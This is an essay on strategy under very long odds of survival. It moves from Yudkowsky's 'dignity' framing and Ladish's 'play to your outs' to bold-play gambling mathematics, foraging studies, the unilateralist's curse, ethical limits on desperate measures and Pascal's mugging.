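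One reader interpreted Yudkowsky's advice in a way that doesn't require averaging log-odds. On this reading, Yudkowsky recommends maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, and also warns against wishful thinking and advises preparing for surprises. The reader's example of a wishful plan was starting a world war because it might give alignment a 2% chance. The example of useful preparation was electing a president who would heed a warning like Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb.

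### Uncertainty about logic and uncertainty about location

The person who raised the coin objection also asked whether all kinds of uncertainty should count alike, and Tamsin Leake took up the question in a LessWrong post. She distinguishes logical uncertainty, which is about what is true or can exist, from indexical uncertainty, which is about where one is among the things that exist. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, for example, a person who hasn't looked at a quantum coin has indexical uncertainty about whether they are in a world where it landed heads. Uncertainty about an unproved theorem is logical, because the theorem is true in every world or in none.

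Leake imagines two plans for saving the world, each with a 70% chance of working. One will work if a certain theorem is true, and the other if somebody has a clever idea. She prefers the plan that depends on the idea, because somebody would probably have it in some worlds, whereas a false theorem would doom every world. She therefore recommends working to remove logical uncertainty first, so that the remaining uncertainty is indexical (about which world we are in) and the plan succeeds somewhere.

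If there are 100 worlds, the theorem has a 70% chance of saving all of them and a 30% chance of saving none, while the idea saves about 70. The expected number of surviving worlds is the same, so a person who values each extra surviving world equally should be indifferent, as should someone who cares only about their own world. A person would prefer the idea only if they thought the first few surviving worlds mattered more than later ones. One reader pointed out that this is a preference for risks that are independent across worlds, whether or not they are logical. Another saw a case for either plan, because relying on the idea means accepting the loss of 30% of the worlds, while with the theorem everyone succeeds or fails together.

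The example also assumes that whether people have the idea depends largely on quantum chance. If it depends mainly on how hard the problem is, people will have the idea in nearly every world or in hardly any, and the two plans are much more alike than they look.

Leake's distinction does allow one coherent way to average log-odds. Suppose someone's utility is the log-odds of the share of worlds that survive. If a quantum coin decides between a 0.1% and a 1% chance, about 0.55% of worlds survive, which is worth −7.50 bits and is better than a fixed 0.5%. If the choice depends on whether an uncalculated digit of π is odd or even, the share across all worlds is either 0.1% or 1%, and the average of −8.30 bits is worse than a fixed 0.5%. This person has no reason to avoid calculating the digit, because knowing it doesn't change the share of worlds that survive.

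Their preferences satisfy the axioms as long as the share of surviving worlds is never exactly zero or one. But they have to value raising that share from 0.1% to 0.2% as much as raising it from a third to a half, even though the second change saves well over a hundred times as many worlds.

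## A gambler who must reach a target: small bets or one large bet

Betting a small part of one's money at a time makes sense when the bets are favourable and there will be many of them. Someone far behind may have neither advantage. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out what such a person should do. Shepp (2009) retells their story of a debtor whom the mafia will kill unless he repays what he owes. He has only part of the money and can raise the rest only by gambling in a casino, where the odds are against him on every bet.

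In the strategy Dubins and Savage called bold play, the gambler stakes everything he has on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They proved that if he can stake any amount and the odds never change, no other strategy gives him a better chance of reaching the target.

### One unit in hand and eight to reach

Suppose a gambler has 1 unit, needs 8, and bets at even money, so a win pays as much as the stake. In bold play, the gambler stakes everything each time, so three wins in a row turn 1 into 2, 4 and then 8, and any loss leaves nothing. If p is the chance of winning each bet, the chance of success is p³, which is 6.4% when p is 40%.

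The cautious alternative is to bet one unit at a time until the gambler has either 8 or nothing. The mathematician Kyle Siegrist, in an article also called *How to Gamble If You Must*, sets out the theory for both strategies. With x units in hand, a target of a, and q for the chance of losing a bet, the chance of success with one-unit bets is

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

Here q/p is 1.5, so the chance is 0.5/24.6, or 2.0%. Bold play is about three times as likely to succeed, a difference of 1.7 bits.

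With a 60% chance per bet the order reverses, and smaller bets widen the gap in both cases.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 8 at 40% per bet | Chance of reaching 8 at 60% per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| One unit | 2.0% | 34.7% |
| Half a unit | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| A tenth of a unit | about one in two trillion | 98.3% |

This is because making many small bets increases the total amount staked, so the average gain or loss per unit has more effect. At 40%, the gambler loses an average of 0.2 units for every unit staked. Bold play stakes an average of 2.44 units in total before it ends, while one-unit bets stake 4.19, so the cautious gambler loses more on average. At 60%, the gambler gains an average of 0.2 units for every unit staked and wants to stake as much in total as possible, which small bets allow by keeping the gambler in the game for longer. At exactly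 50%, every strategy in the table gives a 12.5% chance of reaching the target.

A gambler can sometimes start with a smaller bet without reducing their chance of reaching the target. With 3 units and a 40% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who stakes all three has a 25.6% chance of reaching 8. The chance is the same if they stake one unit first and then everything on each later bet. Siegrist shows that when the odds are unfavourable, infinitely many strategies are as good as bold play, though some take much longer.

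When two people gamble against each other for all the money on the table, the weaker player should be bold and the stronger one cautious. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes games in which neither player can do better by departing from this pattern. In *Playing No-Limit For Your Life*, the poker writer Bob Ciaffone advises similar caution for a good player who must win $1,000 before losing $1,000, or die. He suggests bringing the money to the table in four lots of $250, avoiding large commitments early in a hand, and picking up small pots that nobody else seems to want. The player is in as much danger as the debtor but doesn't need one big bet, because he expects to win on average.

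An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its money, as in Kelly betting, would refuse every bet at 40%, keep its 1 unit, and never reach 8. The debtor would then certainly die. An agent that maximises the log-odds of reaching the target would still play boldly.

### When a catastrophe resembles the casino

The argument for one large bet holds only if the target is fixed, the bets lose money on average, the odds are known, and any amount short of the target is worthless. Efforts to avert a catastrophe rarely meet all of these conditions.

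The debtor knows what he owes, but nobody knows how much research or international cooperation would avert a catastrophe. The amount needed may also grow, for example if dangerous weapons become cheaper. A growing target doesn't by itself justify caution. Chen (2012) recounts a proof that when the target rises with inflation, bold play is still best for even-money bets that don't favour the gambler. Intuitively, the gambler should hurry before the target gets further away.

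Other changes to the casino matter more. In *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Schweinsberg (2018) examines limits on the size of a bet. Suppose the limit is between a quarter and a third of the target, and the gambler has very slightly less than half the target. If they stake the limit and lose, they will need four wins to reach the target. If they stake a little less and lose, they will need only three, so the smaller stake is better when wins are rare enough. Schweinsberg also cites a result by Dubins that bold play can fail to be the best strategy if the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler has. A small research field might be in this position if more people and money would improve its later chances. Building up slowly might then be better than attempting everything at once.

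Being far from the target is different from having bets that lose on average. The gambler with a 60% chance per bet also starts with 1 unit and needs 8, yet should make small bets. Similarly, a person can think survival very unlikely and still expect careful work to improve the odds a little each year. That person has no general reason to gamble unless ordinary efforts usually do more harm than good or time is very short. With time for only three bets, even the 60% gambler should play boldly, because one-unit bets could get them to at most 4 units.

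Time matters in another way, because delay may itself create chances. Suppose the debtor has a 40% chance per bet, and there is a 10% chance that a relative will pay the rest of his debt tomorrow, provided he hasn't lost his 1 unit. If he plays boldly today, his chance of survival is 6.4%. If he waits and plays boldly only if the relative doesn't pay, it is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.064 = 15.8%.

He should wait unless there is more than about a 59% chance that the mafia will kill him overnight. People facing a more distant catastrophe may likewise gain from a new idea, a change of government or a cheaper technology, so they should usually leave an irreversible gamble until last, unless it only works early. But waiting for help that never comes can use up the time needed for anything else.

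### Not knowing the odds

A gambler who doesn't know whether the odds are good or bad has another reason to bet small. If the gambler with 1 unit thinks the win rate is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, bold play succeeds 14.0% of the time and one-unit bets succeed 18.4% of the time. One-unit bets are better as long as the gambler gives at least about 25% credence to the favourable odds, because they raise the chance of success much more when the odds are good than they lower it when the odds are bad.

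Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1973), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found a strategy that is nearly the best possible whatever the odds, if the casino accepts bets of any size. The gambler holds back a very small reserve and plays boldly with the rest. If they lose the rest, they make tiny bets with the reserve. The reserve will almost certainly grow back if the odds are favourable, and holding it back makes little difference if they are not, because it is so small.

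In a casino that accepts only whole units, information is worth more. Berry and colleagues imagine a gambler who has 5 units, needs 8, and thinks the chance of winning each bet is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. If the gambler knew which it was, staking one unit would be an optimal first move either way. But according to their computer calculations, a gambler who doesn't know should stake three. The best way to continue after a one-unit bet depends on the true chance, so this gambler might choose wrongly.

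In a catastrophe, people are unsure how likely a desperate plan is to work and how bad things would be without it. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving everyone and makes extinction certain if it fails. It looks like a twentyfold improvement to a pessimist who puts survival without it at 0.5%, but a disaster to an optimist who puts survival at 80%. If the pessimist gave even 12% credence to the optimist's figure, their overall estimate of survival without the plan would rise to about 10%, and the plan would no longer help. Few people who are pessimistic about AI could honestly give less than 12% credence to all their colleagues' hopeful views combined.

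### What people lose by failing sooner

Dubins and Savage's debtor dies whether he ends with 7 units or none, but most gamblers can keep whatever money they have left. A gambler who starts with 1 unit, has a 40% chance of winning each bet and values every unit equally should not play at all, because bold play leaves them with an average of only 0.51 units. Even someone sure to lose might prefer one-unit bets because the game lasts longer, with an average of 4.19 bets compared with 1.56 for bold play.

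The time people have left before a catastrophe corresponds to the gambler's longer evening. Suppose extinction is otherwise certain in twenty years, and a plan has a 1% chance of preventing it and a 99% chance of bringing it forward to next year. The plan is the only way to survive, so anyone who maximises the probability of survival must choose it. But each person who would have lived through those twenty years would lose an average of nearly nineteen of them. If averting extinction would give a person forty more years, a 1% chance of that adds less than five months on average. The plan could be worthwhile only for the sake of future generations or something else beyond the lives of people today.

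### Hungry animals

In biology, the energy budget rule is a version of bold play. A small animal that needs three mealworms to survive the night will die if it takes a guaranteed two, but has an even chance of surviving if it gambles on getting either none or four. Under the rule, an animal should prefer the guaranteed food if its average meal is enough to survive on, and the gamble if it isn't.

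Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, tested the rule on 46 wild-caught lizards from southern India. One dish always held two mealworms, and another held none or four with equal probability. After the lizards learned to tell the dishes apart by colour, the researchers covered the food and gave each lizard 28 chances to choose. They offered the satiated group two choices every day, and the starved group two choices every third day with no food in between.

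| Group | Average choices of the constant dish | Average choices of the variable dish |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated (24 lizards) | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Starved (22 lizards) | 7.5 | 10.0 |

In the remaining trials the lizards chose neither dish. The variable dish made up 57% of the starved group's choices and 42% of the satiated group's, a fairly small difference in the direction expected from the rule.

The starved lizards were probably not close to death. They ate about as many mealworms over roughly six weeks as the satiated lizards did in two, but the two groups' changes in body weight did not differ significantly. Banerjee and Thaker inferred from the feeding schedule that the starved group had less energy in reserve, and did not measure the lizards' energy budgets directly.

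Other experiments have often failed to find the switch. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes support for the rule as weak, despite an extensive literature. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice were indifferent between a safe and a risky supply of sugar solution, while mice deprived of food or water avoided the risky one, the opposite of the prediction. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risk when food was a short journey away and were indifferent when it was a long one.

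These failures make it unsafe to assume that animals in trouble generally become bold. They don't affect the mathematics of bold play. A hungry laboratory animal may have no deadline for finding a certain amount of food, and it has to learn the odds from experience.

### Agents with a limited budget

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) shows how an agent can become risk-seeking near ruin without being given a target or a preference for risk. The agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds. It has to stop if the budget reaches zero, and it never bears losses larger than the budget.

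In their gambling example, a silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so the gold coin is worth nothing on average. But an agent with only $1 can lose only $1, so the gold coin is worth an average of $4.50 to that agent in a single round.

With three rounds to play, the agent should start with the gold coin, which gives an average final sum of $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver. With ten rounds, staying solvent is valuable, so the agent should choose silver every time and finish with $11 for certain. Starting with gold would give at most $10 on average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of this result. Agents with a small budget take risks when little time remains and tend towards caution when they have a long future, while agents with a large enough budget choose the option with the best average.

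Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models, each starting with $1. In the ten-round game, all the models they tried chose silver. In the three-round game, three models designed to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose silver. The researchers did not intend this as a statistical test. The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, so the answers mostly show which models could work out the best move and aren't evidence that the models feared ruin or cared about surviving.

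An agent with limited liability can be expensive to employ. If it has $1 and loses $10, somebody else may have to pay the other $9. A larger penalty wouldn't deter the agent, since it already ignores any loss beyond its first dollar. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the employer should instead increase the reward for the safe option, if there is a safe option that avoids the harmful outcome. The same reasoning applies to people who expect to die whatever they do. A credible chance of surviving without a reckless gamble might stop them from taking it, though threats will not.

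## A card player with one way to win: planning for the unlikely case

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, two players draw from shuffled decks, and a player whose life total falls to zero loses. In 2006 the English player Craig Jones played Olivier Ruel of France in the semifinal of a professional tournament in Honolulu. Jones won the deciding fifth game with a draw that MTG Wiki's *Craig Jones* calls the "Topdeck of the Century".

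Snyder's *Char To The Face* describes the position. Ruel had seven life, and his two creatures could deal three damage next turn. Jones had three life and no way of getting an attack through. He held Char, a spell that deals four damage to a creature or a player. The commentator Mike Flores wanted him to destroy Ruel's better creature. Jones aimed Char at Ruel instead, which took him to three life. Jones then drew Lightning Helix, a spell that deals three damage, and won. The win was worth $16,000 in extra prize money.

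Jones told Snyder that his choice was the only obviously correct one, because killing the creature "merely delays Olivier's victory for a turn". Suppose eight of the forty cards left in his deck were damage spells. After Char had hit Ruel, any one of them would win, so Jones had a 20% chance. If he had killed the creature and lived one turn longer, he would have needed seven more damage, which meant drawing the right two spells in a row. The chance of drawing any two damage spells in a row was only 3.6%. His deck did have plenty of damage spells, since Jones says in *The $16,000 Lightning Helix* that his type of deck always includes the full set of Char and Lightning Helix, and at least three copies of another damage spell.

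Players call a card like this an out, meaning any card or event that is still possible and would let a losing player win. They call planning for it playing to your outs. Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, gives the example of a player who will lose unless they draw End Hostilities, a card that clears the board of creatures. They can play normally, or they can play as if the card were certain to come, holding back a creature and protecting their life total. Here is the choice with invented numbers.

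| | Wins if the card comes (5%) | Wins if it doesn't (95%) | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays normally | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| Plans for the card | 60% | 0% | 3% |

Planning for the card triples the chance of winning, a gain of 1.6 bits. The player doesn't have to believe that the card will come. Without it they lose under either plan, so only the 5% of cases in which it comes can make one plan better than the other. The comparison would be the same if the card's chance were 1% or 20%.

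But this result depends on the zeros in the third column. If normal play won just 2.1% of the games in which the card didn't come, and planning for the card meant losing those games, the two plans would be equally good.

People who are far behind often try to make the defeat look respectable instead. A LessWrong post written soon after "Death with Dignity" describes an American football team that is 30 points down with eight minutes left. Short passes would probably bring one or two scores and a narrower defeat. Long passes usually fail, but only they leave time for the four scores the team needs. The writer suspects that coaches choose short passes too often because losing by 14 looks better than losing by 30. Someone who counts log-odds of winning would see almost no value in the short passes, because they improve the margin but hardly change the chance of winning.

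### Ladish's reply to the 2022 post

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on the risks of AI, proposed replacing Yudkowsky's image of a dignified loser with that of a card player. He got the idea from a conversation in which a friend, Eli Rose, brought up the card game Magic. For the sake of argument, Ladish accepts that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he rejects the claim that they should do so by thinking about dying with dignity.

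Ladish objects to the phrase "dying with dignity". Yudkowsky defined dignity as log-odds, but the phrase still makes Ladish think of a patient who is peaceful and has stopped fighting. A good Magic player who is losing, by contrast, is careful and engaged. They know they will lose from most positions like this one, but they keep trying to win until the game is over. Ladish says the two attitudes imply the same strategy but have different connotations.

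They also differ over hope. Yudkowsky told readers not to set their hearts on survival. Ladish says that thinking about a glorious future gets him up in the morning, and that "Hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive." In the discussion that followed, Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for himself, but much less sure that his own would suit people in general. He had just spoken to one leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail, though he said he didn't know how large the effect was.

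Another reader wanted both. They had needed a period of mourning and acceptance, which came in October 2017, but didn't think mourning was the right mood for daily work.

Ladish anticipates the worry that people would pick a comfortable unlikely event and pretend it was going to happen. He distinguishes this from working on something that has to go right for anyone to survive. If survival requires three achievements with a 10% chance each, doubling the chance of one adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, and someone can work on that without assuming the other two will happen.

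The difference matters when the work has a downside. Suppose there is a separate 0.5% chance of survival by another route, which the work would eliminate. Someone who uses all their estimates sees a gain of 0.1 percentage points and a loss of 0.5, and refuses, but someone who has assumed that the other two achievements will happen sees a gain of ten points and goes ahead.

### When nobody knows what the outs are

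Jones knew every card in his deck, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to avert a catastrophe. Several readers thought this was the main problem with Ladish's analogy. One recommended that anybody who adopted it imagine someone screaming "YOU WILL NEVER KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" until it sank in. A person who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed.

This is the same problem as in the third column, where a person who sees no way to survive without their plan will write zero. The true figure might be 2% or 10%, because somebody else has a better idea or because the danger is smaller than it looks. One reader pointed out that if an out is simply that the next few turns go less badly than expected, ordinary good play is usually better than a special plan. A person can make the mistaken assumption without stating it, just by forgetting to ask what other people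 might come up with.

Ladish said that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, for instance by searching for new alignment strategies or for policies that would slow a race between AI developers. A commenter, apparently Ladish, added that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things that an out might require. A critic replied that if the advice is just to learn more about the situation, the card-game analogy adds nothing. That seems right about planning, but it doesn't address Ladish's point about motivation.

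Yudkowsky's word "dignity" may be more useful than Ladish's "outs" when there are no known outs. One commenter compared the work they were most hopeful about to tidying up a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are, which helps with whichever bug turns up. The commenter thought that when two plans both seem to leave a 0% chance of survival, people can still tell which is more dignified, and that this sense picks out the better plan more reliably than their estimates do. The commenter said the case for the word depends on this being true. It also depends on people taking "dignity" to mean acting sanely and caring about the result, rather than avoiding a fuss.

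Wizards of the Coast advises players who can't identify their outs to complicate the game instead. More creatures on the table give the opponent more chances to attack too eagerly or defend too timidly. This works because a player benefits from the opponent's mistakes. The advice transfers badly to a shared danger, where confusion can lead to mistakes that hurt everyone.

A card player also makes all the decisions on their side of the table. One reader doubted that the approach would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, expecting them to do "a bunch of random stuff" and often obstruct one another. Suppose there are ten possible ways to survive, each with a 1% chance, and at most one of them can be real. A group can double the chance of its favourite, but only by cutting the chance of each of the others by a tenth, perhaps by using up money and political goodwill. If one group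 does this, the total rises from 10% to 10.1%. If ten groups do it, each for a different favourite, the total falls to 7.7%, even though each group's effort would have helped on its own.

### Acting as if a convenient assumption were true

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky's imagined questioner uses the card player's argument to defend a clever scheme for saving the world. The questioner proposes to act as though the scheme will work, arguing that everybody dies anyway if it can't and that all of humanity's expected utility lies in the possible worlds where it is feasible.

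Yudkowsky denies this. He thinks that in most of the worlds where people survive, they kept to their real estimates, did what they could to improve bad odds, and were in a position to use luck that nobody had predicted. He considers such luck much more likely than the particular stroke of luck that a scheme's inventor counts on.

He also thinks that people don't stop at one assumption. They meet another unpleasant fact, notice that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it is false too. If someone makes four independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is one in 10,000. Even a plan certain to work in that case adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, a hundredth of what an ordinary plan with a 1% chance would add. The person may not notice, because by the fourth assumption they already treat the first three as true,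 so the step looks like a 10% gamble. Yudkowsky says that if there were a sound argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once.

He next objects that first estimates are far too hopeful in a field where nobody has done anything similar. He compares alignment to building rockets and securing computers. If a scheme seems to have a 40% chance of working, he puts its real chance at 0%, and if it seems to him that it should definitely work, he puts it at perhaps 50%. He doesn't derive these figures from a record of past predictions, so they mostly reflect how strongly he distrusts such estimates.

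Finally, he thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. They take money and people from work that would help in the actual situation, and their inventors have got used to answering every criticism by saying that otherwise everyone is doomed.

None of this refutes Jones. He made one assumption, for one draw, with a good idea of how many cards would save him, and he gave up almost nothing if he was wrong.

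### A plan that depends on a 5% assumption

Yudkowsky's argument allows exceptions, and a numerical example shows how narrow they can be. Suppose the steady course gives a 1% chance of survival, while a special plan depends on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the plan succeeds 30% of the time. If it is false, the plan fails and the 1% chance is lost too.

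The plan's overall chance of success is 5% × 30%, or 1.5%, compared with 1% for the steady course. That is a gain of half a percentage point, or about 0.6 bits of log-odds. A person who trusts these figures should therefore choose the plan, even though it gives up the 1% chance in 95 cases out of 100. But the 30% might be too high.

| Chance of success if the assumption is true | Overall chance with the plan | Chance with the steady course |
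|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

If the 30% is really 10%, the plan halves humanity's chance of survival. If it is 20%, the plan and the steady course give the same chance. Small errors in both estimates also make them equal, for example if the 5% is really 4% and the 30% is really 25%. Somebody who thinks 10% is as likely to be right as 30% should use the average, 20%, and so has no reason to prefer either course.

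Optimism about the plan matters only if it is greater than optimism about the alternatives. If every estimate of success is three times too high, the plan gives 0.5% and the steady course gives 0.33%, so the plan is still the better choice. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to distrust estimates for special plans more than estimates for ordinary work. One good reason is that an inventor considers many schemes and keeps the one that looks best, and the scheme with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

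The claim about what surviving worlds look like is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose people follow the steady course, which has a 1% chance of success, in 99 of every 100 worlds, and choose the plan, which has a 1.5% chance, in the other one. About 98.5% of the surviving worlds will then have followed the steady course, even though the plan was the better choice. Most surviving worlds may contain steady people just because steady people are common. To compare the two policies, we need to know how often each succeeds when people try it.

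People may also be able to avoid the choice by finding out whether the assumption is true before they commit themselves. They would then use the plan in the 5% of cases where it had a chance and keep to the steady course in the other 95%, which would make their chance of survival 1.5% + 0.95%, or 2.45%. Jones couldn't look at the top card of his deck, but someone with a scheme for averting a catastrophe can often run a small test first. On these figures, the test would add more to the chance of survival than choosing the better course over the worse one.

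### Breaking moral rules for a small gain in the odds

This problem is most serious when a plan requires lying, theft or violence. Yudkowsky's questioner asks whether it would help to tell people everything is fine, so they stay calm and keep giving money. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If a real chance of survival then appeared, they would immediately need the trust of people they had deceived for years.

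Yudkowsky uses bank robbery to explain why some people miss this. Asked whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people immediately think of the chance of being caught, the cost of insurance, and life in a society where nobody trusts anybody. Others count only the money the poor receive. They may feel that robbery is wrong, but they don't recognise that their reasons are about consequences. Yudkowsky tells these people to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

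One commenter on the post, who had no higher goal than preserving humanity, disagreed and thought people should break moral rules for even a one in 100,000 chance of success. The commenter suggested mass propaganda to slow AI down, and pairing two researchers so that one controlled an electrode in the other's pleasure centre. Someone who was apparently Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway. He was more cheerful about desperate plans that do no damage when they fail.

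A one in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people is not trivial, since it amounts to 80,000 lives in expectation. The better reply came from a reader who said that most people can't estimate effects that small and systematically get even the sign wrong. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a lie would add one in 100,000 to it. If the lie also makes people trust its tellers less, and this lowers the original 1% by one part in a thousand, the whole gain is gone, and nobody can predict the side effects of a propaganda campaign that precisely.

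Not knowing whether an act will help or harm isn't always a reason to do nothing. If an act is 60% likely to add one in 100,000 to the chance of success and 40% likely to subtract the same amount, it still adds one in 500,000 on average. If the possible harm is twice the possible benefit, the average is negative. Readers of Ladish's post worried about this kind of imbalance, since a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He also found it frustrating that anyone would need to be told not to be violent.

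Another commenter suspected bias in the opposite direction. People who claim to judge everything by results can cite side effects and unintended consequences to keep a rule they like, and they can easily stop looking for further effects once they reach the conclusion they wanted. This is a fair criticism of anyone who finds that breaking a rule never leads to even slightly better results, but it doesn't make the commenter's one in 100,000 any easier to measure.

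### When any one of many people can act

When each member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if each person's judgement is unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

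In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, N people each consider an action whose true value to everyone is V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, one person refrains with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

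| People able to act | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the average estimate is correct. But the most hopeful person decides for everyone, and the more people there are, the more mistaken that person is likely to be.

The plan with the 5% assumption shows how much harm this can do. If the plan's true chance of success is 10% when the assumption holds, launching it cuts survival from 1% to 0.5%. If four groups each have a 16% chance of misjudging the plan, at least one will launch it about half the time, even though any given group would probably refrain. The average chance of survival then falls to 0.75%. Yudkowsky's forecast about AI companies has the same structure. If several careful companies hold back but one judges its system safe, that company's decision determines the outcome.

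Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information, though they may still disagree. They can also ask what it would mean if their own estimate were the deciding one, which happens only when everyone else thinks the action is a mistake. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary as much as the errors do, two people do best if each acts only on estimates more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four people, the threshold is 1 standard deviation.

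A simpler remedy is to let the group decide. People could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and respect the result. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, although it would leave the decision to one person's judgement. Under rules like these, people can keep their own opinion of the plan as long as they don't act on it.

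The same reasoning applies to anyone who can block something good, because when a plan needs unanimous agreement, the most pessimistic person decides whether it goes ahead. It is therefore a reason for caution about vetoes as well as risky action. It isn't a reason to avoid ordinary research that doesn't affect anyone else's chances.

History makes the case less clear because, as Bostrom and colleagues grant, much progress has come from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a bias towards acting alone could have been useful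 in earlier centuries, when strong deference to authority held people back. They also suggest that the imagined vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to publish.

The model also treats people's errors as independent. Pessimists who have read the same essays may all underrate the steady course in the same way. Adding people would then raise the chance of a mistake by less than the table shows, but a vote among them would also be less likely to catch it. Such a group would do better to consult people who don't share its forecast.

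### Consequences and principle

The arguments from lost trust, misjudged signs and the unilateralist's curse are all about consequences, and so is the arithmetic of the 5% plan. Someone who cares only about survival can accept all of them. Someone who believes in moral duties can use them too, and Bostrom and colleagues say their advice doesn't depend on a particular moral theory.

These arguments are weakest for the people most tempted by desperate measures, because they think there is little chance of survival left to damage. If survival has a 1% chance, a small loss of trust can cancel a gain of one in 100,000. But if the chance is only one in 100,000, the side effects would have to destroy it completely to cancel the same gain.

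Yudkowsky also argues from principle, and this argument gets stronger as the odds get worse. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, and he asks why anyone would break a moral rule for something that won't save the world. He leaves open what he would do if breaking the rule would save everyone, so he seems to give moral rules very great weight without treating them as absolute.

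That argument works only if Yudkowsky measures the benefit in probability, since one bit of log-odds adds far less probability to a nearly hopeless cause than to an even chance. If lying is equally wrong in both cases, the benefit might justify it for the even chance but not for the hopeless cause. Someone who took dignity points literally would be equally willing to lie for either. Yudkowsky's ethical limits are another reason to think that he didn't mean log-odds as a final measure of value.

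Suppose somebody could tell a single lie that nobody would ever discover, and knew that it would add one in 100,000 to the chance of survival. This case separates principle from consequences completely, because trust, reputation and bad estimates no longer matter. The commenter who wanted desperate measures would tell the lie. Yudkowsky's remark about price suggests that he would refuse. But many people would lie to save 80,000 lives for certain, and any of them who would refuse here have to deny that one chance in 100,000 of saving eight billion people is worth as much.

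## A tiny chance of an enormous good: whether to pay for it

If someone values a one in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people by the average number of lives it saves, they have the same reason to pay for a far smaller chance of a far larger good. A stranger could therefore get money from anyone who maximises expected value by promising a large enough good, however unlikely he is to be telling the truth. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to live a religious life.

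### The mugger's arithmetic

Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks him for five dollars and threatens, if he refuses, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still, but takes only a few symbols to write.

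That brevity worried Yudkowsky because he was thinking of an AI that gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Adding one symbol to the threat lowers its probability only modestly but can multiply the number of victims enormously, so the least likely threats would dominate the AI's decisions. He had no solution, though he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

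Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with numbers small enough to multiply. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he can work magic and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. He values every happy day equally, however many he already has. The expected gain from paying is

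10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

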